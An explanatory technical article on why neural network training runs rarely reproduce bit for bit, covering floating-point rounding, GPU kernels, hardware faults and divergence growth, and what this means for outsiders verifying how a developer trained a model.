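# Bit-for-bit reproducibility of neural network training, and why tiny weight differences matter for verification

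## What does bit-for-bit reproducibility mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit example data. Training is bit-for-bit reproducible if a second run of the same recipe (same code, same settings, same data in the same order) ends with exactly the same weights, down to the last bit. Two ordinary runs of the same recipe usually end with slightly different weights, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and not always at the same points in the calculation.

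A lack of bit-for-bit reproducibility is mostly a debugging nuisance for someone who only wants a working model. It is a bigger problem for an outsider who wants to confirm how a developer trained a model and on which data. The obvious check is to rerun the recorded training and compare the weights, but a difference is hard to interpret if honest reruns differ too.

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and runs it through the network. It computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and steepness in which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Then an update rule, the optimizer, moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the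 loss. In the simplest rule the new weight is

w′ = w − η·g

where g is that weight's entry in the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the move.

Optimizers for large models usually keep some memory between steps. The common rule Adam holds two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m′ = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g  
v′ = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The weight then moves by roughly η·m′/√v′, so the size of the move depends on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Someone who has the weights at step 1,000 but not m and v cannot compute step 1,001 correctly.

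For this reason a checkpoint, the saved copy of a run at one moment, holds the optimizer state along with the weights. The optimizer state can take more space than the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, trained so that outsiders could audit it. Each weight takes two bytes and each of its two averages takes four, so the weights take about 3 GB and the averages about 13 GB. To continue a run exactly, you also need its place in the data. The saved state for OPEN-1B includes the number of documents already used from each source, the state of the random number generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text that did not fill a complete training window.

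### How a computer stores a weight

A weight is a floating-point number, which is similar to scientific notation but in binary. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the digits, called the significand. The 32-bit format fp32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits. The 16-bit format bf16, which Google developed for machine learning, also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 stored significand bits, so it covers almost the same range as fp32 with far fewer values.

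A weight of 0.01 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, and bf16 has 128 equally spaced values between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶. The nearest to 0.01 is (1 + 36/128) × 2⁻⁷, or 0.0100098, and its neighbours are 0.0099487 and 0.0100708. Adjacent values are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, about 0.6% of the weight. In fp32 the same interval has 2²³ values, so the gap near 0.01 is 2⁻³⁰, roughly one ten-millionth of the weight.

This gap is the ULP, the unit in the last place. It doubles at each power of two as numbers get larger, and near 1 the bf16 ULP is 2⁻⁷. It also depends on the format, so "the weights differ by one ULP" is incomplete unless the format is named. Near 0.01, one bf16 ULP equals 65,536 fp32 ULPs. Within a given format, one ULP is the smallest difference that two unequal weights can have.

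To compare two sets of weights one can subtract them, which requires both files. Or one can compare hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, here 256 bits, and a change to any bit of the file changes the fingerprint unpredictably. The smallest possible case is a file with a single bf16 weight in it, two bytes long. With the high byte first, the bytes 31 32 in hexadecimal store about 2.590 × 10⁻⁹, and the bytes 31 33 store the next value up, about 2.605 × 10⁻⁹. The files are one ULP apart and differ in one bit of sixteen. Their SHA-256 hashes begin with 6b51d431 and 3fdba35f, and the remaining digits are just as unrelated. (The same bytes are the text characters "12" and "13", so anyone with a command line can repeat this.)

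Likewise, if one weight among billions in a real checkpoint is off by one ULP, the hash differs as much as it would for an unrelated network. Equal hashes are therefore very strong evidence that the files are identical, but unequal hashes don't show how much the weights differ. Hashes can also differ when the weights are identical, for example if two programs write them in a different order, so the two sides have to agree on a layout beforehand.

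### Four different claims

People use "reproducible" for at least four claims about a training run, and these vary a great deal in strength.

In its weakest form, bit-for-bit reproducibility means that repeating a training run on the same machine gives exactly the same weights. MathWorks' *Reproduce Network Training on a GPU* demonstrates this with a small image network on one graphics processor (GPU), an NVIDIA RTX A5000. The example first trains the network twice, resetting the random seeds (the starting values of the random number generators) before each run, and the weights still differ slightly. When it resets the seeds and also permits only deterministic algorithms, two further runs give identical weights. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial model by recording each run's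 sources of randomness and patching its non-deterministic operations.

Bit-for-bit reproducibility can also mean getting the same bits on another machine of the same type, where "type" has to cover much more than the chip model. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of a widely used training library, limits its advice to "a specific platform, device, and PyTorch release". It also describes an optional feature that times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, so timing noise can change the choice on the next run. The number of chips matters too. Donaghy and colleagues point out that ordinary data loaders deliver batches in a different order when the number of parallel workers changes. An outsider with eight GPUs of the right model therefore does not have the same type of machine as a developer who used forty-eight of them, unless the developer designed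 the run to allow for the difference.

A still stronger claim is that training produces the same bits on different hardware, such as two GPU models, or a GPU and an ordinary processor. PyTorch's documentation does not guarantee this across platforms, or between processor and GPU, even with identical seeds. Some software offers a partial guarantee. For example, an NVIDIA library for basic GPU operations lets a programmer choose between three settings for a reduction (the combining of many numbers into one, usually a sum): no guarantee, the same result on each run on one GPU, or the same result on different GPUs. The last setting covers only the reduction, which is one part of a training step. The whole step is reproducible across hardware only if every operation in it is. Donaghy and colleagues claim that their run meets this condition across NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors.

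The remaining claim is that a second run reaches a similar loss or test accuracy, even if all the weights differ. This is often the right standard for a scientist who wants to know whether a method works, and a published recipe with open data can meet it. However, it does not show that a particular file of weights came from a particular training run, because many different runs, including runs on somewhat different data, can end at about the same loss.

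*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports equal MD5 hashes for trained weights across independent runs "on the same hardware", which could mean one machine or several of the same model. It also reports that the starting weights, before any training, had the same hash on four different GPU models. Neither result shows that trained weights match across those four GPU models. MD5, an older hash function, is fine for catching accidental differences, but attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so it is a poor choice when one side may be cheating.

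Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment. They call it bitwise reproducible if it returns the same bits across different hardware, so a difference of even one unit in the last place (ULP) rules it out. A run can therefore be deterministic on one GPU and still produce a different result from an identical run on another GPU model.

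This usage is sensible but not universal. NVIDIA uses "determinism" for all of its settings, including the one that applies across different GPUs, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) uses "numerical determinism" to mean getting the same bits "whenever and wherever it runs". It is therefore worth asking which machines a developer's claim of deterministic training covers.

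Separating these claims also reduces some apparent disagreements in the literature. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, write that hardware noise is irreducible and that no two training runs return exactly the same final weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* cites the U.S. Software Engineering Institute's opposite view that the irreproducibility of machine learning is largely a myth that careful engineering dispels. The statement by Choi and colleagues is literally false, as the MathWorks example shows, but it is much closer to the truth for large runs that use ordinary software and that somebody else repeats on other machines. Controlling seeds and internal concurrency, as the Institute recommends, mainly makes training deterministic on a given platform.

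### One step, or the whole run

Reproducibility can also refer to a single step or to the whole run. Let Sₜ be the state of a run after t steps (weights, optimizer state, and position in the data), so that S₀ is the starting state. Reproducing one step means loading the recorded Sₜ, applying the recorded batch, and comparing the result with the recorded Sₜ₊₁. Reproducing the whole run means generating S₀ from the seed, carrying out every step, and comparing the final weights with those of the original run.

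Repeating a full training run takes far more computation than checking a single step. The run that Donaghy and colleagues describe had 80,957 steps and kept 48 GPUs busy for about four weeks. They call repeating all of it on one machine infeasible and propose instead that many independent auditors each check individual steps.

Dividing the work this way verifies the whole run if the matches are exact. If S₀ is correct, the step from S₀ gives exactly S₁, the step from S₁ gives exactly S₂, and so on to the end, then a run from the seed must arrive at the recorded final state. Nobody has to carry out that full run. Thousands of people can each verify one step, using different machines if the arithmetic is bitwise reproducible across them.

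Approximate matches do not chain together in the same way. Each check starts from the recorded state, not from the slightly different state that the previous check produced, so the error resets to zero at every check. A run might therefore pass every check and still end some distance from the recorded weights when repeated from the seed. Local closeness is evidence about each stretch of the run, but it does not by itself show that the recipe leads from the seed to these weights, or even near them.

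### Checking somebody else's run

The trainer is the party that trained the model, and the verifier is the party that checks the trainer's claim about how it was trained. Choi and colleagues call them Prover and Verifier. They consider a trainer who used data that the verifier's rules forbid and therefore reports a different dataset. The trainer gives the verifier a training record (a "training transcript" in their paper), which contains the training data, the code and settings, including the random seeds, and a series of checkpoints from the first weights to the last. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see all of this and will keep it confidential, which is a strong assumption when the data and weights are trade secrets.

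The verifier's basic tool is replay, which means loading a checkpoint from the record, running the recorded training from there, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment. Replaying every segment would take as much computation as the original training, and Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. A verifier therefore replays a few segments and checks the rest with tests that need less computation.

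If honest replay always returns the recorded bits, a replay that does not match the recorded checkpoint shows that the record is wrong or incomplete. This does not prove fraud, since the trainer may have forgotten to log a setting or a software version, but the verifier is entitled to an explanation.

Now suppose that honest replay returns slightly different bits. The record has 0.0100098 for some weight and the verifier's machine arrives at 0.0100708, one bf16 ULP higher. Perhaps the trainer was honest and used a different GPU. Perhaps the trainer left a few documents out of the record, and their effect on this weight was about that small. The hashes disagree in both cases and cannot tell them apart. **A mismatch no longer proves that the record is false.**

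Choi and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem, which includes a term for noise that neither side controls and requires only that the verifier accept an honest record with high probability. In practice, the verifier has to measure the distance between the replayed and recorded weights and choose a tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as honest. Too small a tolerance rejects honest trainers, while too large a tolerance could let false records pass. A sensible value depends on how much honest replays differ, and therefore on what causes the differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) divides the causes into the order of operations in software and the design of the hardware.

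## Why does the same recipe give different bits?

Most of the differences come from one property of floating-point arithmetic: the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Take the bf16 numbers 256, 1 and 1. Between 256 and 512 the bf16 ULP is 2, so the format contains 256 and 258 but not 257. The exact value of 256 + 1 lies halfway between two neighbours, and the usual rule for ties selects the neighbour whose last significand bit is 0. Here that neighbour is 256. So

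(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256  
256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

With one more 1 in the sum, three orders of addition give three different answers. Adding from left to right gives 256 again. Adding in pairs, (256 + 1) + (1 + 1), gives 258. Adding the three ones first gives 256 + 3, whose exact sum, 259, does not exist in bf16. This is another tie, and it rounds to 260. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that moving the brackets can change the result even when every individual addition is rounded correctly.

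Longer formats have the same problem, but at later digits. *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, an essay by an early member of the team behind Google's TensorFlow library, gives an example in fp32. Adding 0.00000005 to itself and then adding 1 produces 1.00000012. Starting from 1 and adding 0.00000005 twice produces 1, because the sum rounds back to 1 each time.

GPUs usually add up bf16 products in fp32 and round only the total to bf16. Reordering the additions usually leaves the stored value unchanged, since it affects only the last fp32 digits. But if two fp32 totals fall on either side of a midpoint between bf16 values, the stored results differ by one bf16 ULP.

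### How a chip adds up a long list

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, often thousands of them. An ordinary processor could add them one after another, but doing that on a GPU would leave nearly all of its thousands of arithmetic lanes idle. The GPU instead splits the list into pieces, sums each piece in parallel and combines the partial sums.

In one common scheme for parallel reduction, lane i adds number i to number i + n/2 in a list of n numbers. The lanes repeat this on the n/2 sums until one number remains, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. This groups the additions differently from adding the numbers one after another, so the bits may differ. The grouping is the same on every run, so the same GPU running the same program gets the same result each time. Another parallel reduction that splits the list differently can still give a different result,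 even if both are deterministic.

The sum stops being deterministic if the program combines the pieces in order of arrival. The simplest such program uses atomic addition, an instruction that adds a number to a shared memory location without letting any other lane interfere halfway. This ensures that no contribution is lost, but it doesn't fix the order in which contributions arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what the order depends on: which groups of lanes are waiting for memory, what the cache holds, the clock speed, whether the chip has slowed down because of heat, and how the memory controller reorders requests. None of this appears in a training record. Two runs on one GPU with identical code, seeds and data can therefore give different bits.

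Before 2025, much of the evidence on this subject concerned atomic additions. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of 64-bit numbers and found that the totals changed by around one part in 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶. They then summed 100 lists of a million numbers 10,000 times each on a GPU and compared the results with a fixed-order sum. The errors roughly followed a bell curve when the program used atomic additions only to combine partial sums, but not when it added every number atomically. A verifier who sets a tolerance by assuming that noise from honest runs is Gaussian may therefore set it wrongly.

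Shanmugavelu and colleagues also tested the PyTorch operations documented as potentially nondeterministic. Only a handful varied over 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100. One of these, `index_add`, adds rows of one array to chosen rows of another, and networks that process graphs use it heavily. The researchers trained a small graph network 1,000 times to classify 2,708 scientific papers by topic, with `index_add` as the only source of nondeterminism. After ten passes through the data, all 1,000 networks had different weights, though they reached similar losses. When the researchers used the deterministic version of the operation in both training and prediction, the variation was exactly zero.

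A single sum with no fixed order is thus enough to make a whole training run unrepeatable. The experiment provides less evidence about how common such sums are in current language models, which rely mostly on matrix multiplications.

### The choice of kernel

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS contains many kernels for the same multiplication. They cut the matrices into tiles of different sizes, and some also split each long sum among several groups of lanes. The library selects a kernel based on the shapes of the matrices, the number format and the library version. Each kernel adds the numbers in its own order.

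When a model runs on several inputs at once, the number of inputs in the batch changes the shape of the matrices. This may change the kernel, and with it the bits computed for the first input, even if that input stays the same. Cankaya tested this and found that the first input's results depended on how many other inputs there were, but never on the words in them. However, batches of four and five sometimes gave the first input identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), apparently because the library was using one kernel for all batch sizes. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernels cuBLAS used and had to catalogue them shape by shape.

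The same shape, chip and library version lead to the same kernel, unless PyTorch is set to time several kernels and keep the fastest.

### Additions inside the tensor core

Software controls the order of additions only down to the level of a single instruction. In modern NVIDIA GPUs, circuits called tensor cores multiply small tiles of matrices and add up the products in one instruction, and their wiring determines how they do this.

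On the A100, for bf16 inputs, the circuit takes eight products and a running total. It aligns all nine numbers to the largest within a 26-bit window and cuts off whatever falls below the window. It then adds the aligned numbers as integers and truncates the result to fp32. One instruction chains two such blocks to cover sixteen products. Integer addition is exact, so the order within a block doesn't affect the result. How the products are grouped into blocks can affect it, because the largest number in a block determines how many bits of the others are kept.

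Other GPU generations use different block sizes and windows, so a program that uses tensor cores can give different bits on an A100 and an H100 even if it fixes the order of every addition it controls. The general-purpose cores on the same chips perform one scalar operation at a time, so a program that uses only those cores can fix the entire order of additions.

### Different instructions for the same formula

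Even a calculation without a long sum can give different bits. The expression a × b + c appears throughout a neural network. A chip can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a fused multiply-add, a single instruction that rounds once at the end. Donaghy and colleagues note that the results can differ by one ULP. The gap can be far larger if the addition cancels most of the product. With a = b = 1.0078125 and c = −1.015625, all bf16 values, the exact product is about 1.015686. Rounding it to bf16 gives 1.015625, so separate instructions return 0, while the fused instruction returns about 0.000061.

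The compiler usually makes this choice for the programmer, and compilers for different chips tend to make it differently. In one case Cankaya found, NVIDIA's compiler fused a multiplication in one function with an addition in another, which a reader of the source code would have no reason to expect.

Chips also differ in how they handle extremely small numbers. In fp32, the smallest positive number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called subnormals, have fewer significant digits and are slow to compute with. According to Donaghy and colleagues, NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep subnormals by default, while Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. Subnormals can arise in training because Adam averages the squares of gradients, and the square of 10⁻²⁰ is 10⁻⁴⁰. The weights might well be the same, because Adam adds a small constant to the square root of this average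 before dividing by it, but the optimizer state would differ, and so would a hash of the checkpoint.

Exponentials, sines and similar functions are another source of differences. The standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correct rounding for basic operations such as addition, but not for these functions. NVIDIA GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots in special units with built-in lookup tables. Cankaya found that the results are deterministic but deviate from correct rounding by up to 2 ULP, and that the tables depend on the chip's architecture. In software, the sine and cosine functions in NVIDIA's library differ slightly from those in a common Linux library, and a new version of either library can change some results.

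Division can also give different bits. Donaghy and colleagues found that a processor divides an array by a whole number with correct rounding, while NVIDIA's software multiplies it by a precomputed reciprocal. In bf16, dividing 5 by 3 gives 1.6640625. The reciprocal of 3 rounds to 0.333984375, and multiplying that by 5 and rounding gives 1.671875, one ULP higher. The two methods agree if the divisor is a power of two. Training programs divide constantly, for instance to average gradients over the parts of a batch.

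### Random numbers, data order and many machines

The causes so far change the last digits, but random numbers can change every digit, because a training program uses them to set the starting weights. It also uses them to shuffle data and sometimes to switch off random parts of the network. The same seed does not guarantee the same numbers, because the generators differ. Donaghy and colleagues report that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed. Even on NVIDIA GPUs, the generator spreads its work over thousands of lanes, and the way the program divides the task determines which lane gets which number.

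The order of the training data can change with the number of workers. Each worker typically has its own slice of the dataset, its own random generator and its own queue of examples, so step 100 trains on different documents when the number of workers is different. A verifier who compares the weights then sees the effect of different training data, which can easily be larger than any rounding error. This discrepancy is one of the easier ones to rule out if the trainer logs the exact contents of each batch.

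Suppose that both sides do use the same batch at each step. They may still divide it differently. In data-parallel training each GPU computes the gradient on its share of the batch, and the GPUs then exchange and add up their results. With six examples on two GPUs the sum is

(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) + (g₄ + g₅ + g₆)

and on three GPUs it is

(g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄) + (g₅ + g₆)

The way the machines communicate adds further brackets. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, adds contributions in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and on the algorithm and channels it selects for the layout of the network. Donaghy and colleagues tried summing the same contributions on a single device and matched NCCL's result to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit. A verifier with one GPU cannot reproduce NCCL's order by default, because one GPU has no network layout from which to derive it. (They replaced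 NCCL's operation with one that adds in a fixed order.)

### Which of these conditions matter in practice?

Despite this list, experiments that Cankaya published in June 2026 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest that exact agreement is possible with ordinary software for inference, which means running an already trained model. Cankaya rented various NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud providers and ran language models in two widely used programs, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, without modifying them or switching on any deterministic mode. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' output probabilities and, in Transformers, also some of the vectors inside the network.

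Repeated runs gave identical bits when the following stayed the same:

- the GPU product, such as an A100 with 80 GB;
- the software, including the CUDA toolkit (NVIDIA's programming platform), PyTorch, the inference program and its code for attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other;
- the quantization, meaning the compact number format in which many deployed models store their weights, together with the kernel that unpacks it;
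- the number of GPUs that share each layer;
- the batch size.

A100s from different providers produced exactly the same results, even though one plugs into a standard slot and the other into a server board. Running the model on one GPU or splitting its layers across two or four also made no difference, because passing numbers from one layer to the next involves no arithmetic.

Cankaya found one exception, in some models whose weights are stored as integers. Qwen 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, gave repeatable outputs with one unpacking kernel and varying outputs with another. The second kernel's source code contains atomic additions, which were the only source of genuine nondeterminism in these tests.

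The effect of updating CUDA varied widely. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100. Between 11.8 and 12.1 (12.0 in a footnote), however, the hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) of a 7-billion-weight model differed by 1 to 5% of their length, even though both versions implement the model correctly. Cankaya attributes this to new rules for selecting kernels. The difference grew well beyond the last digit because each layer computed with the slightly different output of the layer before.

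Cankaya ranks the remaining causes more roughly. Number format and quantization had the largest effects, followed by the attention code, then the GPU product, then batch size and how the GPUs share the work.

The important distinction for a verifier is between conditions the trainer can record and conditions it can't. If the bits depend only on things like the GPU model, library version and batch size, an honest trainer can in principle record enough for somebody else to obtain the same bits. With atomic additions, the trainer would also have to record the order in which the contributions arrived. Cankaya's results suggest that most of the "noise" in inference comes from recordable conditions, at least on NVIDIA hardware and for the programs tested.

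They do not establish the same for training, which Cankaya lists as a limitation. Inference only runs data forward through the network. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradient by working back from the loss through the layers, and then an exchange of gradients between GPUs. In Cankaya's examples, FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, uses atomic additions for gradients on some of its code paths for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and some normalization kernels, which rescale the vectors between layers, do the same for their weight gradients. Deterministic alternatives exist, but somebody has to select them. Using the same seeds was also not enough by itself in the MathWorks example.

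When engineers compare training runs on different vendors' GPUs, they usually accept much less than equal bits. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta trained tens of models on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and treats a training loss within 0.3% as numerical parity. That is a reasonable test of whether the AMD version works, but it doesn't show that the weights are equal.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

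Rounding on healthy hardware can give two different answers, both acceptable. A defective chip, however, can return a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced one case to a single GPU at ByteDance. The correct result of a matrix multiplication was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity.

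Memory chips in data centres use error-correcting codes, which detect and repair flipped bits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the circuits that do arithmetic lack this protection. It describes how checking hashes during training revealed defective GPUs. The same checks also exposed software bugs, including ones that let copies of the model diverge when they should have stayed identical.

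*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two public figures for how often silent corruption occurs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate. These figures count only the incidents the companies noticed, and Lei and colleagues report that most of theirs triggered no alarm in the training software.

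The best direct evidence of how the errors affect a model comes from Ma and colleagues, who paired 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones. To exclude ordinary rounding differences, they used a compiler that fixes the order of all instructions and confirmed that every healthy machine gave the same result. Any remaining difference had to come from the hardware. They then measured the damage at three levels.

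The machines' error rates within single layers varied widely. Three showed no errors in this test, while the worst got an average of 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of attention calculation. The error in a single step's gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length. Over a longer training run, the loss curves looked the same as on healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One machine computed correctly for about 450 steps before its weights began to diverge.

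Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-weight model (trained it a little further) on question-answering tasks. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers changed no more than they would after a different shuffle of the data. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the finished model scored 0%, compared with about 91% on healthy hardware.

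These machines had already failed tests, and each trained its model alone, so the study shows the effects of corruption more clearly than a large run with one bad GPU among thousands would. Still, it is good evidence that a normal loss curve does not rule out corruption. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, reached a similar conclusion by deliberately flipping bits in two small language models. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

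Defective chips are also hard to catch by repetition. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they replayed the workload that had first revealed the problem, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, since many failed only on particular data. About 40% of the defects appeared around a year after installation, so a chip that works when a project starts may become defective before it ends. Ma and colleagues found that one machine produced errors at every step in normal operation but very few when they slowed it down to inspect each layer, so a replay under lighter load could miss the fault entirely.

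This means an honest and complete training record can contain a segment that no healthy machine will reproduce. Alternatively, the verifier's own chip might be the faulty one. If training is otherwise bitwise reproducible, the verifier can replay the segment on a second machine. Two independent replays that match each other but not the record point to an error in the record. If honest replays differ anyway, the verifier can't distinguish the corruption from rounding differences. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason for making training deterministic.

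A dishonest trainer could blame a bad chip for a segment that does not match. At the rate Lei and colleagues observed, that excuse is believable for an occasional segment of a large run, but much less believable for a tenth of the segments, unless the mismatches all trace back to the same few GPUs.

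## How does a rounding difference grow during training?

Suppose two runs of the same recipe agree bit for bit until one weight comes out one ULP higher in the second run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the second run now computes a slightly different gradient, for other weights as well as the one that differs. The next update may bring the two runs closer or push them further apart, depending on the shape of the loss around the current weights.

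### The gap after one step

Under plain gradient descent, the first run moves from w to w − η·g(w), where g(w) is the gradient at w. The second run starts from w + d, where d is the list of differences between the two sets of weights, and moves to w + d − η·g(w + d). Subtracting the first result from the second gives the new gap:

d′ = d − η·[g(w + d) − g(w)]

For a small gap, the term in brackets is close to H·d. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives how quickly the gradient of weight i changes as weight j changes. The two runs may also round differently, which adds a fresh error r at every step. Writing d(t) for the gap after t steps,

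d(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH)·d(t) + r(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves d(t) as it is. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the same relation without the rounding term.

Along certain directions, H simply multiplies the gap by a number h, the curvature of the loss in that direction. Each step then multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

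| Curvature h | Factor 1 − ηh | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | halves at each step |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same, apart from new rounding errors |
| −0.01 | 1.001 | grows by 0.1% per step |
| 25 | −1.5 | changes sign and grows by half at each step |

The gap shrinks if ηh is between 0 and 2. The loss then curves upward, and both runs move towards the same minimum. If h is negative, the loss curves downward and the runs move apart. The gap also grows if ηh is above 2, because each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. A network has as many of these directions as it has weights, so a difference that shrinks in almost all of them can still grow in one.

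Even a shrinking gap rarely disappears, because each step adds new rounding errors. If each step halves the gap and adds a new error of up to 10⁻⁹, the gap settles below 2 × 10⁻⁹. That is harmless for most purposes, but the hashes of the weights still differ.

### How long does it take?

If the gap grows by a constant fraction a per step, it reaches (1 + a)ⁿ times its original size after n steps. Growing from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² means growing by a factor of ten million, so

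n = ln(10⁷) / ln(1 + a)

At 0.1% growth per step, this takes about 16,100 steps, and at 1% it takes about 1,620. Large training runs often have tens of thousands of steps, so they can be long enough even at the slower rate.

New rounding errors at each step make the gap reach a given size sooner. Suppose the existing gap grows by 0.1% per step, and each step adds an error of 10⁻⁹ along the direction in which the gap grows. The gap then reaches 10⁻² after about 9,200 steps if all the errors have the same sign, or typically about 13,000 if their signs are random.

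Real growth rates are not constant, as a loss with a single weight already illustrates:

L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4

A loss with gradient w³ − w has two minima, at w = 1 and w = −1, and a local maximum at 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1. One run starts at 10⁻⁹ and another at −10⁻⁹, both with a learning rate of 0.1. The curvature near 0 is −1, so the gap between them at first grows by 10% per step. By step 250, one run is within 0.01 of 1 and the other is within 0.01 of −1. The curvature at both minima is 2, so the gap has stopped growing. It has gone from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 2, and both runs have the same loss.

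Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in real image networks and found that the weights moved apart, but not exponentially. The distance between the weights also hardly depended on the size of the original perturbation, whereas the linear formula predicts that a gap that starts a hundred times larger stays a hundred times larger. The formula is useful for understanding why gaps grow, but not for predicting the distance between two finished networks.

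In one experiment, researchers took a network already trained on one set of images and fine-tuned it on another, perturbing the weights at the very start of fine-tuning. Making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance between the weights only from 39.4 to 40.4.

### Adam and near-zero gradients

Adam can magnify small differences because, unlike plain gradient descent, it divides each weight's averaged gradient by that gradient's typical size.

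Take a weight whose gradient is the sum of many contributions that almost cancel. Contributions near 1 have an fp32 ULP of about 10⁻⁷, so the total could come out as 10⁻⁷ in one run and −10⁻⁷ in another that adds them in a different order. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, the two updates differ by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adam's first update has the size

η·|g| / (|g| + 10⁻⁸)

where 10⁻⁸ is the usual constant that prevents division by zero. Here that comes to about 0.0009, close to the full learning rate, and the two runs apply it in opposite directions. Their weights end up 0.0018 apart, a gap about nine million times larger than under plain gradient descent.

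The effect is much weaker for a weight that has recently had larger gradients. If those gradients were typically around 10⁻³, Adam divides by roughly that amount, and at the usual setting the newest gradient contributes only one tenth of its value to the running average. The same change of sign then alters the update by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Adam should therefore magnify rounding differences most during the first few steps, and later in weights whose gradients have long been close to zero.

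Kwok and colleagues found that their image networks were less stable with Adam than with ordinary gradient descent. They suspect the cause is the curvature of the regions Adam reaches, and they didn't test for changes of sign. The example shows a possible mechanism, but it is unclear how much of the measured instability it explains.

### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how the smallest possible change to one weight affects a training run. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then trained it again with every source of randomness fixed and one first-layer weight changed by one fp32 ULP. Such a change could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

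After one pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes they differed by 2.33 points, and after three by 10.42, with one network at 30.85% and the other at 41.27%. The gap then narrowed, and by the end of training, after 500 passes, the original network reached 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen repeated this for 100 runs, changing a different randomly chosen weight by one bit each time. Pairs of the finished networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. When they instead varied everything they could (the starting weights, the order of the data, the random alterations of the images and the GPU's own nondeterminism), the figure was 10.7%.

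They also trained linear models, which have no hidden layers, and a one-bit change altered none of the test predictions. This fits the formula for the gap, because the loss of a linear model has no negative curvature. When they added a single fully connected hidden layer, the networks disagreed on 23.4% of the images. On the much easier task of recognizing handwritten digits, networks disagreed on only 0.30% of the images after a one-bit change, and on 0.56% when all the sources of randomness varied. Sensitivity to rounding therefore depends on both the network and the task.

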